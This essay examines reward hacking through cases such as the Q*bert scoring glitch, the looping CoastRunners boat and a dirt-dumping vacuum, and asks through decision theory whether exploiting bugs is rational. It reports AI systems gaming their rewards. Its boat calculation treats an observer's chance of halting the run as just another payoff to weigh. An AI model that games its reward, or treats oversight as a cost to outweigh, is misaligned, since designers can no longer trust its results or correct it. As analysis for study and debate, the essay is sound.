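# Is it irrational to exploit a bug? Utility maximisation and the line between a glitch and a property of the environment

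## A game-playing program that earned nearly a million points from a fault

Reward hacking, also known as specification gaming, occurs when a program earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend. Often the program relies on a fault in its environment, called a bug or glitch, such as a simulator that lets a ramp slip through a wall or a video game that fails to count a death. Engineers call behaviour that profits from such a fault an exploit. Decision theorists commonly call an agent rational when it does whatever best serves its own preferences, so an exploit may be the smartest move available even though it can look like a malfunction. Which description is right depends on whether the program has preferences, what they are, and who decides what counts as a bug.

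A well-documented case comes from *Back to Basics*, a paper posted in February 2018 by three computer scientists at the University of Freiburg (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2018). The year before, researchers at OpenAI had trained game-playing programs with an evolution strategy, a method that alters a program at random and keeps the alterations that work. The Freiburg group set out to learn whether OpenAI's refinements mattered, not to find bugs. They tried a much simpler version from the 1970s on eight Atari games, including Q\*bert. After the longer of two training times, the simpler version did significantly better in 9 of 24 comparisons and worse in 7.

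### The game and the training

Gottlieb released Q\*bert in the arcades in 1982. The Freiburg group used the 1983 port for the Atari 2600. Parker Brothers published the port, and Arcade History, an online catalogue of old games, credits Dave Hampton with programming it. It has six rows of cubes instead of the arcade game's seven, and fewer enemies. The player hops a character called Q\*bert diagonally around a pyramid of cubes, which change colour as he lands on them. Once every cube has the right colour, the round ends and a new pyramid appears. The player starts with four lives and loses one each time Q\*bert falls off. A snake called Coily chases Q\*bert, and the player is meant to get rid of him by hopping onto a flying disc at the pyramid's edge, so that the snake leaps after Q\*bert and falls.

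According to the instruction manual (Parker Brothers, 1983), a player earns 25 points for a cube, 500 for luring Coily off the pyramid, and 3,100 for completing a round. The pyramid's six rows contain 21 cubes, so a clean round on the first level earns roughly 3,600 points, and a player would need about 275 such rounds to reach a million. The player gets an extra life after completing the first five rounds and another after every four rounds beyond that, regardless of score.

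The player in the experiment was a neural network with about 1.7 million adjustable numbers, which were random at first. It received four recent screen images, shrunk and turned grey, and produced a value for each joystick movement. The program made the movement with the highest value. To train the network, a second program made 798 copies of it, added small random changes to each, let every copy play one game and ranked the copies by score. It averaged the changes in the 50 best copies, giving the most weight to the top scorers, added this average to the network, and made the next 798 copies from the result. Each training run took ten hours on 400 processors, and the team did three runs per game.

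Two choices in the set-up favoured odd results. Chrabaszcz and colleagues let a game continue after the first death, to allow strategies that span several lives. They also left rewards uncapped, though other researchers sometimes cap them, so one large prize counted for more than several small ones. They remark that this drew their networks towards behaviour that earned large rewards, which sometimes meant neglecting the game's main aim. In Space Invaders, for example, the best network hit the mother ship every time it flew past. The training program counted points and did not check whether a copy of the Q\*bert network had finished its pyramid.

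### Two odd ways to score

Two of the Q\*bert solutions stood out. In one, the network scored some points in the ordinary way and then stopped working on the pyramid. It let the snake, Coily, come up beside Q\*bert, then made Q\*bert jump off the edge. Coily jumped after him and died, which earned points. Q\*bert then came back, and the network repeated the move over and over.

In the other, the network completed the first pyramid and then hopped from cube to cube, seemingly at random. The game didn't move on to the next round as it should have. The platforms started to blink and the score rose rapidly, reaching nearly a million points by the 25,000-step limit. Chrabaszcz and colleagues wrote that they did not know why.

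The finished network did not trigger the blinking pyramid reliably. The team tested it on 30 games, each starting with a random number of idle steps (up to 30) to vary the openings, and it scored low in 22 of them. The mean score was 263,242 points, with a standard deviation of 433,050. Eight games of about 970,000 points and 22 of a few thousand would produce both figures, which suggests that no game ended near the mean.

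Someone choosing a network to play for points would still pick the one that found the glitch, because its average score is by far the highest, even though it misses the glitch almost three times in four. The networks from the other two training runs averaged 16,673 and 5,137. The best result from the Freiburg group's reconstruction of OpenAI's method was 12,775.

### One leap, described twice

The paper came out again later in 2018, in the proceedings of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, with a different account of the leap. In the preprint, Chrabaszcz and colleagues say that Q\*bert loses a life but gains enough points from killing the snake to earn it back. On that account, the leap was a good strategy within the rules, and they used the word "bug" only for the blinking pyramid. In the conference version, they write that both behaviours exploit bugs. They say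 the leap turned out to rely on a known bug in which the game, for some unknown reason, does not count the jump as a lost life, so the network can repeat it indefinitely.

The printed rules support the later account, because Parker Brothers gave extra lives for completed rounds and a network that never completes a round would earn none. Players' records also support it. The Atari Compendium, a collectors' site, lists a glitch in which the player leaps off the top of the pyramid, to the right, with Coily close behind. The player loses no life and can run the score counter past its limit without leaving the first pyramid. However, the site lists the Freiburg leap as a separate but similar glitch, which works to the left and from a different cube. Whether the network found a known bug or a new variant of one depends on whether the two leaps count as the same bug.

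The network still made the same hops next to the same snake and collected the same points, but the authors now knew more about how the game handled the death and what players already thought of it.

### Whose fault was the blinking pyramid?

The researchers called the blinking pyramid a bug from the start, and few people have disagreed. It took longer to establish where the fault lay. The BBC's *AI finds novel way to beat classic Q\*bert Atari video game* quoted Warren Davis, the best-known maker of the arcade original. Davis said that it "certainly doesn't look right" and doubted that the arcade version would do the same. But he was judging by eye, and he said he was not familiar with the code of the port, which somebody else had written.

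Some players suspected the emulator, the software that imitates an Atari console on a modern computer. In a forum thread that mckafka99 (2018) opened in March, one member tried to move Q\*bert after finishing the level, failed, and wondered whether the researchers' emulator was to blame. If it was, the fault would have been in the researchers' tools rather than in Hampton's game. By early April another member reported that he had done it on his own console by following the network's pattern, pausing for a split second when the level ended, and then moving. The conference paper also mentions a reproduction on the original console. According to the Atari Compendium, without the pause a red Coily appears and the next round begins as normal.

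Another member of that thread recalled triggering the glitch as a player by tugging at the joystick while the end-of-level bonus was still running, though he usually died before he could benefit from it. His recollection is weak evidence, but it is a reason to be cautious about the conference paper's claim that the bug was previously unknown. Players may have come across it without anyone writing it down.

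The best account of the cause is a theory that a member called ChildOfCv proposed in 2020, in another thread begun by LS650 (2018), after studying how the game uses its memory. ChildOfCv had not tested it. In this account, the timer that counts down the end-of-level bonus is stored directly after a list of the horizontal positions of falling objects. Coily sometimes moves two cubes instead of one. If he does so at the wrong moment, he ends up in a nonexistent seventh row, and the game keeps writing his position over the timer. The timer never reaches zero, so the level never ends. If the theory is correct, the console ran Hampton's code exactly as written, and the "glitch" was an ordinary consequence of that code.

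### Agent, environment, policy, reward, utility

An *agent* is anything that chooses actions based on what it observes, including people, firms and programs. Here the agent was the network together with the rule for picking its highest-valued movement. A *policy* is the rule an agent uses to turn observations into actions, and the training was a search for policies with high scores.

The *environment* is everything outside the agent that responds to its actions. In Q\*bert, that includes the pyramid, the snake, the cartridge's code, the emulator and the routine that keeps the score. It also includes parts that work badly, such as a timer that a snake's position keeps overwriting.

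*Reward* is the number a learning program receives after each step and is trained to accumulate. In this experiment it was points. *Utility* is a number that represents how strongly an agent prefers an outcome. The two coincide for a player who cares only about points, but not for one who wants to see the last level. The Freiburg training program used the score to decide which copies to keep, but this does not show that the finished network preferred a high score to a low one, or that it had any preferences.

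### Is it rational, and is it a bug?

Whether it was rational to hop off the pyramid and whether the uncounted death is a bug are separate questions, though people tend to confuse them. Exploiting a bug does not show that the network went wrong somewhere, nor does maximising its score show that the uncounted death was only a property of its environment and not a bug.

The February version of the paper described the leap as a clever trade, and the conference version described it as a bug. The leap earned the same number of points either way, so the new label gives an agent whose goal is points no reason to stop.

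The reverse inference also fails. Even if everyone agrees that the leap is an excellent way to get points, that doesn't settle whether the game should have counted the death. To settle that, one would have to ask what Hampton intended, what Parker Brothers promised in the manual, or how players treat the matter. The manual is of limited help. It gives the object of the game as "To score as many points as possible by changing the color" of the cubes. A defender of the network can cite the goal of scoring as many points as possible, but a critic can reply that the points are supposed to come from changing the cubes' color.

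Other examples from the same games cover the remaining combinations. If Q\*bert jumps off a bottom corner of the pyramid, he wraps around the screen. The Atari Compendium lists this as a bug, but Q\*bert loses a life in the fall, so an agent that wanted points would be foolish to seek it out. Luring Coily off with a flying disc earns 500 points and is described in the manual, so it is good play that involves no bug. In Seaquest, an undersea shooting game, most of the Freiburg networks dived to the bottom, fired left and right, and soon died for lack of oxygen. This was poor play even by the score, and nobody has attributed it to a bug.

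Whether the leap is a bug can affect whether it is rational to make it, but only through what the player wants. Some players want to beat Q\*bert as Parker Brothers meant people to play it. They have a reason to avoid the leap if it is a bug, so they need to know whether it is one before deciding what to do. A player who wanted only points could agree that it is a bug and keep exploiting it.

### More recent cases

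Q\*bert is an old game and the Freiburg network was small, but this sort of behaviour still occurs. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 first-hand accounts of surprising behaviour from the work of more than 100 researchers; 16 of the accounts are newly documented. The paper concludes that the tendency is "commonplace in modern AI". The accounts show that the behaviour recurs in unrelated projects, but not how often it happens, since people write down the strange cases and forget the dull ones.

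In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent circled a lagoon, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It never finished the race, but it scored on average 20 percent more than human players. In the strategy game StarCraft II, agents rewarded for damaging enemy shields let the shields recover so they could damage them again. In a simulated game of hide-and-seek, the seekers learned to stand on boxes and surf them across the floor to the hiders' shelter, because the simulator let agents push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground.

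Dharna and colleagues sort such cases by where the flaw lies. In CoastRunners and StarCraft, the scoring worked as written but rewarded the wrong thing, and the usual repair is to change the reward. In hide-and-seek, the reward was reasonable but the simulated physics had a gap, so the repair is to change the environment. They add that the boundary is fuzzy because rewards and environments jointly define a task. The Q\*bert leap could fall on either side, depending on the version of the Freiburg paper. If the preprint is right that the points for the snake earn back the lost life, the remedy would be to award fewer points for the snake, whereas if the conference version is right, it would be to count the death.

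## The case that exploiting the fault is rational

The defence of exploits begins with the fact that someone can stop one by changing the reward or repairing the environment, without changing the agent. In an example from *Specification gaming*, a post from the AI company DeepMind (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), engineers used reinforcement learning (RL), in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error, to train a robot arm to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one. They rewarded the arm for the height of the red block's bottom face, and it flipped the red block over. Krakovna and colleagues blame the way the engineers specified the task "rather than any flaw in the RL algorithm". They write that such behaviour is "a good sign" for researchers who only want to know how well an algorithm pursues an objective.

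They add that a weaker algorithm might have missed such a trick and stayed closer to what its designers had in mind. This counts against the view that exploits are lapses in reasoning, since better reasoners should have fewer lapses. Similar methods have also produced a move that experts admire. In 2016 the program AlphaGo, playing the Go champion Lee Sedol, made a move on the fifth line that players learn to make only on the third or fourth. David Silver, who was there with DeepMind's team, recalled in an interview quoted by Dharna and colleagues that Go players thought the operator might have made a mistake. AlphaGo won the game. Krakovna and colleagues put this move and the flipped block on one spectrum, and admit that they have no objective way to tell the two kinds of solution apart.

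A powerful search can serve a silly aim, so the cleverness of an exploit does not show that it is rational. Anyone who calls it rational needs a reason to judge its rationality without also judging the aim.

### Reason and its ends

The classic argument comes from the philosopher David Hume, who called reason the "slave of the passions" in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). He meant that people can use reason to work out how to get what they want, but not to decide what to want. He even claimed that it is not contrary to reason for a man to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on his finger. For Hume, a desire is unreasonable only if it rests on a false belief or if the person pursues it by means that will not work.

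Suppose a player wants only points. On Hume's view, she makes a mistake if she leaps off the Q\*bert pyramid in a version of the game that counts the death, because she is wrong about what the leap will do. But wanting points from a leap is not a mistake merely because it is odd. Philosophers use the term "instrumental rationality" for this standard of choosing good means to one's ends, whatever the ends are.

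Its usual modern form is expected utility theory. The theory ranks actions by their expected utility, which is the average of the utilities of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

EU(action) = Σ probability(outcome) × utility(outcome)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates expected utility maximisation with a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella. The chance of rain is 60 percent. Getting wet has a utility of 0, staying dry while carrying an umbrella 5, and staying dry with free hands 10. Taking the umbrella is worth 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it is worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it.

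The utilities are the walker's own, so someone who loved getting soaked would put different numbers into the same formula and leave the umbrella at home. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), this is a minimal account of rationality, which sets aside the question of which desires are appropriate.

### Four axioms and a theorem

In 1944, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave an influential account of why a rational agent should average utilities instead of guarding against the worst case or hoping for the best. They began with preferences between lotteries, meaning options that yield various prizes with known probabilities. They showed that these preferences must satisfy four conditions, or axioms, for an agent to count as maximising expected utility. The encyclopedia's example of three holidays illustrates them.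 A traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam.

- *Completeness*: the traveller can compare any two options. Offered Bangkok and Cardiff, she prefers one of them or is indifferent, and never finds them beyond comparison.
- *Transitivity*: her preferences line up. If she likes Cardiff at least as much as Bangkok, and Bangkok at least as much as Amsterdam, then she likes Cardiff at least as much as Amsterdam.
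- *Continuity*: some lottery between the best and the worst option is exactly as good as the one in the middle. She might be indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a ticket with a three-quarters chance of Cardiff and a one-quarter chance of Amsterdam.
- *Independence*: mixing the same third prize into two options does not reverse her preference between them. If she likes Bangkok at least as much as Amsterdam, she likes a coin toss between Bangkok and Cardiff at least as much as a coin toss between Amsterdam and Cardiff.

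Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if a utility function fits those preferences. Such a function gives each outcome a number, and the agent likes one lottery at least as much as another exactly when the first lottery's expected utility is at least as high. If Amsterdam gets 0 and Cardiff gets 1, Bangkok must get 0.75 to match the traveller's indifference.

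The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. If Amsterdam had utility 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok would have 4, and the traveller would make the same choices. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number and adding any constant leaves the choices unchanged, so the function is unique "up to positive linear transformation". The Celsius and Fahrenheit temperature scales likewise differ only in their zero and the size of their degrees. The relative sizes of the gaps stay fixed, so the step from Bangkok to Cardiff is always a third of the step from Amsterdam to Bangkok.

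The gaps between utilities matter because a ranking alone is not enough to make a risky choice. Suppose the walker's utilities were 2 for getting wet, 4 for staying dry with the umbrella and 8 for staying dry without it. The order is the same, but leaving the umbrella at home now has an expected utility of 4.4, compared with 4 for taking it.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as known, but someone who only suspects that a glitch exists seldom knows them. The statistician Leonard Savage dealt with that case in 1954. He started from an agent's preferences among acts whose results depend on the unknown state of the world, and derived a probability function for the agent's beliefs and a utility function for its desires.

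None of these axioms restricts what the outcomes are. If we replace the three cities with a wrecked boat, a finished race and a long stay in the lagoon, an agent that likes the lagoon best can still satisfy all four of the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. The axioms rule out inconsistent preferences, but a steady preference for lagoon points is consistent.

### The money pump and its limits

Results of this kind provide the most compelling arguments for maximising expected utility, according to the reference article *Decision Theory, Philosophical Perspectives*. But the theorem alone does not show that anyone should obey the axioms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the argument also requires that the axioms are requirements of reason and that an agent whose choices fit the formula really has the beliefs and desires it describes. Philosophers dispute both premises.

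The best-known argument for obeying transitivity is the money pump. Suppose the traveller's preferences are circular. She likes Bangkok at least as much as Amsterdam, and Cardiff at least as much as Bangkok, but she prefers Amsterdam to Cardiff. She holds a ticket to Amsterdam. A dealer offers to swap it for a ticket to Bangkok, and then to swap that for a ticket to Cardiff, and she accepts both times. He then offers her the Amsterdam ticket back for the Cardiff ticket and $10, and she accepts again. Every trade agreed with her preferences, but she now has her original ticket and $10 less, and the dealer can repeat the cycle.

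Decision theorists call an agent with cyclic preferences exploitable, a sense of the word unrelated to exploiting a bug. The CoastRunners boat drives in circles, but its preferences need not be cyclic. It ends each lap with more points, whereas the traveller ends each circuit worse off by her own standards.

Some writers extend the money pump argument to advanced AI systems, which they say will maximise expected utility because anything else would leave them open to a guaranteed loss. The philosopher Adam Bales rejects this in *Will AI avoid exploitation?*, which Riley Harris summarises for the Global Priorities Institute. Bales points out that an agent can violate continuity and still never accept a sure loss. For example, no ordinary utility function fits an agent that would pay for any chance of its favourite outcome, however small. Such an agent may pay again and again and get nothing,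 but no single trade guarantees a loss, because the favourite outcome could have come up each time.

Bales also doubts that competition would force agents to be unexploitable. Companies compete, yet their boards often decide by majority vote, and majority voting can produce exploitable preferences even when no individual voter has them. Avoiding every possible money pump is computationally intractable, and much of the effort would go toward guarding against trades that nobody will ever offer.

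Independence has its own famous problem, which the French economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. In a version of his example, people choose between $2,400 for certain and a gamble with a 33 percent chance of $2,500, a 66 percent chance of $2,400 and a 1 percent chance of nothing. Many take the certain money. They then choose between a 34 percent chance of $2,400 and a 33 percent chance of $2,500, and many of the same people choose the chance of $2,500. The second choice is the first with a 66 percent chance of $2,400 removed from both options, so independence requires people to choose the same way each time. No utility function fits both of their choices, yet many philosophers see nothing irrational in making them.

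These objections weaken the claim that every rational agent maximises expected utility. They weaken the defence of exploits less, because it needs only the claim that an agent which prefers more points to fewer does nothing wrong by taking the larger number. Continuity and independence concern gambles, so they matter only when the exploit might fail, as the Q\*bert glitch did in 22 of 30 test games.

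A further argument for exploits with uncertain payoffs rests on long-run averages. If an agent takes the same gamble many times, its average gain will almost certainly be close to the gamble's expected value. Critics reply that people choose a career or a spouse only a few times, and that an extra dollar matters less to the rich than to the poor. Neither objection has much force for a program that plays one game thousands of times, provided each point is worth as much as the last.

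Suppose the Q\*bert network that found the glitch has a true chance of 8 in 30 of triggering it in any one game. Over ten games, its chance of missing the glitch every time would be (22/30)¹⁰, or about 4.5 percent. One success brings in roughly 970,000 points, while the better of the two networks that never found the glitch would total about 167,000 over ten games. The glitch-finder comes out ahead about 95 times in 100. A player with only one game and a bet on passing 10,000 points would probably do better with the steadier network, because that player's utility is not proportional to points.

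### The textbook definition and the vacuum cleaner

Computer scientists have their own definition of a rational agent, and a well-known textbook gives an example of one that behaves absurdly. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Russell and Norvig (1995) imagine a cleaning agent whose owner measures success by the amount of dirt it cleans up. They warn that a clever agent will inevitably bring in a load of dirt each morning and quickly clean it up. In a later edition's version of their chapter *Intelligent Agents*, a vacuum cleaner cleans up the dirt, dumps it all on the floor and cleans it up again. If each round takes ten minutes, the machine collects the same dirt 48 times in an eight-hour shift.

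To Russell and Norvig, this vacuum cleaner is rational. They define a rational agent as one that picks the action it can expect to score best on a performance measure, given what it has perceived and the knowledge it started with. The measure scores the sequence of states the environment goes through. "With a rational agent, of course, what you ask for is what you get," they write. Their remedy is to change the measure, for example by awarding a point for each clean square at each moment, so that dumping dirt lowers the score. They advise designers to reward what they want to see in the environment rather than the behaviour they expect to bring it about.

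Under the definition, an agent is rational if it chooses well on the available evidence, even if it then fares badly. Russell and Norvig imagine a man who crosses an empty street to greet a friend and is killed by a cargo door falling from an airliner. Nobody would call him irrational. Similarly, it is not irrational for an agent to risk its run on a glitch that usually works, even if the glitch then fails, or to play the ordinary game if it has never come across the glitch.

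A rational agent also cannot ignore what it learns. The textbook's cautionary example is the sphex wasp, which drags a caterpillar to its burrow and then goes in to check that all is well. If an entomologist moves the caterpillar a few inches during the check, the wasp drags it back and checks again, and it will do this dozens of times without changing its plan. By the textbook's standard, a points-seeking boat that has learned how many points it can earn in the lagoon, but still heads for the finish every time, is more like the wasp than a boat that circles the lagoon is, even though the circling may remind people of the wasp.

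Not every trick is rational under this definition. Russell and Norvig insist that the measure must score states of the environment, because an agent that graded itself by its own opinion could get a perfect score by deceiving itself. A vacuum cleaner that covered its own dirt sensor would gain nothing under a measure that counts clean squares. The machine that dumps dirt is different because it does collect all the dirt it gets credit for.

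A critic can also ask whose measure counts. In the textbook, the measure typically comes from the designer, and a utility function is the agent's internal version of it. According to a set of online notes on the chapter, also called *Intelligent Agents*, an agent that maximises its utility is rational by the external measure provided that the utility function agrees with that measure. The dirt-dumping machine passes the textbook's test under the measure the designer actually set, which is the one Russell and Norvig apply, but it fails if the true measure is the clean floor that the owner wanted.

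### A model with no entry for intention

Russell and Norvig recommend writing down an agent's performance measure, environment, actuators and sensors before building it. Their example measure for an automated taxi includes whether the trip is legal, along with speed, safety and profit. A designer who cares about the law can therefore include it in the measure. But the description has no separate entry for whether the designer foresaw a given way of scoring well.

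The same gap appears in the mathematics of reinforcement learning, where it supports an argument about relabelling. The standard model of an environment is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of moving from one state to another after each action, a reward for each move, and a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks a reward for every step of delay. The most that an agent can expect to earn from a state *s* onwards, written V(*s*), satisfies this equation:

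V(*s*) = max over actions *a* of Σ P(*s′* | *s*, *a*) × [R(*s*, *a*, *s′*) + γV(*s′*)]

Here *s′* is the next state, P is the probability of reaching it, R is the reward for the move and γ is the discount factor. In every state, an optimal policy takes an action that achieves this maximum.

Suppose two people watch the Q\*bert network leap off the pyramid. They agree about everything that happens, including where Q\*bert lands, what the snake does and how many points appear, but one calls the move intended and the other calls it a bug. Neither label is a term in the equation, so both people get the same values and the same optimal policy.

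The encyclopedia entry *Decision Theory* sets out a principle called Frame Invariance, which holds that the evaluation of an act should not depend on how someone describes its consequences. People often violate this principle, for instance when they judge the same sums of money differently depending on whether they are presented as gains or losses. On this view, an agent that gave up points because somebody had renamed their source would be making a similar mistake.

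However, the argument covers only disagreement about intentions, not about facts. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot that was meant to learn to walk but hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. Its designer had made wrong assumptions about the simulator's physics, under which sliding would have been impossible. The model built on those assumptions and the simulator are different decision processes with different optimal policies, and the robot was acting in the simulator.

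A designer's opinion can also affect the best policy, but only through the probabilities and rewards, which the model already includes. If she regards the leap as a bug, she may stop the game when she sees it, which changes the probabilities, or deduct points for it, which changes the reward.

Finally, the agent may care about the label, like the player who wants to beat Q\*bert as its makers intended. For her, a million points from ordinary play and a million from a glitch are different outcomes, and Frame Invariance does not require her to value them equally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to John Broome the rule that a difference belongs in the description of an outcome if it matters to the agent, and otherwise cannot alter her preference. Critics suspect that a rule this flexible could excuse any behaviour.

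In *Expected Utilitarianism* (2020), Heather Roff, a research analyst at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, observes that words like "hack" and "exploit" have a negative connotation, but argues that the behaviour they describe "really isn't negative from an agent's perspective". An instruction to maximise permits and even encourages it. It is bad only relative to an outside standard, such as what the designer wanted.

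Roff draws a comparison with the utilitarian philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who held that the children's game of push-pin is worth as much as poetry if it gives as much pleasure. We say that a father who plays push-pin all day and ignores his children is doing wrong, but to say so we have to appeal to a goal other than his pleasure. Roff thinks reinforcement learning inherits the old faults of utilitarianism, and she intends the comparison as a warning about such agents.

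With the phrase "from an agent's perspective", Roff also claims more than the relabelling argument supports. The equation shows which policy earns the most, not whether the program wants the reward. Elsewhere in the paper, she says that a reinforcement learner maximises by trial and error, without reference to the overall goal. Her claim holds only if the agent cares about points.

### The boat race as a calculation

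In CoastRunners, an agent that seemed lost scored more than it could have by completing the course in the normal way. OpenAI's researchers had included the game in an internal benchmark because they assumed that the score would reflect progress towards the finish. In their account, which Dharna and colleagues quote, the boat repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track.

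An example with invented numbers shows when such a choice makes sense. Suppose finishing the race earns 100 points at step 50 and ends the run. Each lap of the lagoon takes 10 steps and earns *x* points when completed, and the boat can keep lapping forever. The discount factor is 0.99, so each step of delay reduces the value of a point by 1 percent. The agent cares only about discounted points.

The value of racing is 100 × 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60.5. The value of looping is a sum over all future laps:

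*x* × (0.99¹⁰ + 0.99²⁰ + 0.99³⁰ + …) = *x* × 0.99¹⁰ / (1 − 0.99¹⁰) ≈ 9.46*x*

Looping therefore wins when 9.46*x* is more than 60.5, that is, when a lap earns more than about 6.4 points. Doing a few laps before racing doesn't change the threshold. If the finish is still 50 steps away after each lap, the boat faces the same choice again, so if one lap is worthwhile, the next one is too.

Now suppose that an observer has a 10 percent chance on each lap of stopping the run before the boat scores. The boat gets its first lap's points with probability 0.9, its second lap's with probability 0.81, and so on. This lowers the value of looping to about 4.37*x*, so a lap must now earn about 13.8 points for looping to beat the race.

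| Points per lap | Racing | Looping, no risk | Looping, 10% risk per lap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60.5 | 47.3 | 21.9 |
| 10 | 60.5 | 94.6 | 43.7 |
| 15 | 60.5 | 141.9 | 65.6 |

At 10 points a lap, the exploit is the better choice only if the risk of being stopped is below about 5 percent a lap. A boat that nobody will stop should therefore use it, but one that faces the 10 percent risk should not. An agent that knew the risk was 10 percent and looped anyway would be irrational by its own standards, even if it cared nothing for the race or its designers' wishes. If it had no evidence that anyone was watching, looping would still be rational, and an interruption would be bad luck, like the falling cargo door.

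The defence of exploits thus yields no general licence. It makes each one depend on payoffs and probabilities, and sometimes the intended route wins.

Small changes to the reward can also change the result. Suppose the designers add one point per step for staying afloat. This bonus favours looping, because a boat that finishes at step 50 collects 50 points, while a boat that loops collects them forever. Adding the same constant to every utility would not alter the choice, but this bonus differs between outcomes. After discounting, it adds about 39 to the value of racing and 99 to the value of looping. If nobody stops the boat, a lap then needs to earn only about 0.06 points for looping to win.

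Krakovna and colleagues explain the real boat's behaviour similarly. The game's targets supplied a *shaping reward*, a reward for progress towards a goal. Such rewards can change the optimal policy unless they are "potential-based", meaning that each position has a fixed value and the agent receives only the change in that value as it moves. Discounting aside, a boat driving in circles would then gain no net reward, because the changes cancel out when it returns to where it started. The lagoon's targets, however, reappeared and gave their full reward every time. Dharna and colleagues add that the boat would probably not have learned to circle if the targets had been laid out a little differently.

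### Points without end

The calculation depends heavily on the discount factor. With a factor of 0.999 instead of 0.99, a lap worth slightly less than one point is enough to make looping the better choice. With no discount and no time limit, there may be no answer to what the boat should do.

Racing straight to the finish then earns 100 points. One lap followed by the race earns 100 + *x*, two laps earn 100 + 2*x*, and adding another lap before finishing always raises the total. So there is no best plan among those that finish. Lapping forever doesn't solve the problem, because the total then grows without limit. The same is true for a boat that idles for a thousand steps between laps. The boat that doesn't idle does better at every stage, but we can't rank it higher by comparing totals, because neither total is finite.

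An online essay, *Consequences of the Non-Existence of Perfect Theoretical Rationality*, reduces the problem to a game in which a player names any finite number and receives that much utility, with no time or effort required. Whatever number she names, she could have named a larger one. If picking a big number and stopping were enough for perfect rationality, a player who stopped at 999 would count as perfectly rational, although someone offered a straight choice between 999 and a million would be foolish to take the 999. The essay concludes only that one has to show that a maximum exists before asking what a perfect maximiser would do. A maximum does exist whenever the agent has a finite number of options and each has a finite utility.

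Calling the endless lagoon infinitely good would not rescue the theory either, because von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities must be finite. An agent that valued the lagoon infinitely would give up a guaranteed finish for any chance of getting there, however small, and would violate continuity just as Bales's agent does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), an entry on the rivals to expected utility, lists infinite and unbounded value among the four major challenges to the theory.

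Actual experiments usually have a time limit, like the 25,000 steps in Q\*bert, so there is again a maximum score. Suppose the boat has 1,000 steps, no discount and nobody to interrupt it, and earns 10 points a lap. Racing straight to the finish earns 100 points, and circling until the end earns 1,000. The best plan earns 1,050, by circling for 95 laps and then heading for the finish with 50 steps left.

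## The case that maximising utility is not enough

If the goal is to score points, the boat's best plan is to circle for ninety-five laps and then head for the finish. A critic can accept this calculation and still deny that the circling is rational. The calculation follows what Morris and Ripstein, in *Practical Reason and Preference*, call the traditional theory of rational choice, which requires little of an agent's ends beyond a complete and transitive ranking. Some critics object that any behaviour can meet so weak a standard. Others think a person can be irrational in what she wants, however well she pursues it, so they add a standard of *substantive rationality*, which requires an agent's ends to be reasonable in themselves.

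### A utility function for everything

The sphex wasp looks clearly irrational when it keeps dragging its prey back to the burrow, but it still maximises some utility function. One such function assigns 1 to every course of events in which the wasp does exactly what it in fact does, and 0 to every other.

The recipe works for any agent. Write π for its policy and *h* for a complete history of what it observes and does:

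u(*h*) = 1 if every action in *h* is the one that π prescribes, and 0 otherwise

For any policy π, we can define a utility function that gives its highest value, 1, to an agent that follows π. We can do this for a boat that circles the lagoon, a boat that finishes the race or a boat that rams the harbour wall until time runs out. Every behaviour therefore maximises some utility function, so doing so cannot show that an agent's behaviour is rational.

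The defence of exploits survives this objection if the defender names the utility function in advance. Suppose the boat's utility is discounted points and nothing else. If circling earns only 5 points a lap, racing is worth more, so a boat that circles anyway is failing to maximise its utility. The claim that the boat maximises points is therefore informative, because it could be false. A defender who sees the boat circling and concludes that it must value circling has only chosen a utility function to fit the behaviour.

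Another response is to change what utility measures. A review of José Luis Bermúdez's book *Decision Theory and Rationality* describes a version of the theory in which utility stands for how good an outcome is rather than how much the agent prefers it. This version could assess kinds of choices the agent has never faced. But according to Bermúdez, it could no longer guide action, because people cannot use the relation "better than" when reasoning about what to do.

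### Maurice's holidays

The recipe for the wasp is an obvious trick, but the philosopher John Broome found the same emptiness in a defence that people use seriously. Mamou (2018) reconstructs Broome's example in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*. Maurice prefers staying at home to going to Rome, and going to Rome to going mountaineering, but he prefers going mountaineering to staying at home. Because these preferences are circular, a dealer could use a money pump on him.

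Maurice has an explanation. If he stayed at home when he could have gone mountaineering, he would look like a coward, whereas nobody thinks a man a coward for turning down Rome. He therefore counts four outcomes instead of three, and ranks them like this:

home (having refused Rome) > Rome > mountaineering > home (having refused the mountains)

Utilities of 3, 2, 1 and 0 fit this ranking, which is no longer circular. Philosophers call this finer division of outcomes *reindividuation*.

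Redescribing the options this way can defend any set of choices. If we label each option with the alternative that Maurice turned down for it, his three options become six outcomes. Each of his three choices is then between two outcomes that appear in no other choice, so his preferences cannot form a circle, whichever way he chooses. Transitivity was supposed to rule out circular preferences, but now it rules out nothing that Maurice could do. It still applies to a comparison between mountaineering and staying at home having refused Rome, but nobody can offer him that choice.

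Broome considers two ways to stop this, both stricter than the rule that a difference counts if it matters to the agent. Under his *principle of individuation*, two outcomes are different only if some difference between them makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Under his *requirement of indifference*, Maurice may draw as many distinctions as he likes, but he must be indifferent between two outcomes unless some difference between them makes a preference rational. If looking like a coward is no good reason to prefer one way of staying at home to another, then the two ways are either a single outcome or two outcomes that Maurice must like equally. In both cases, his preferences are circular again.

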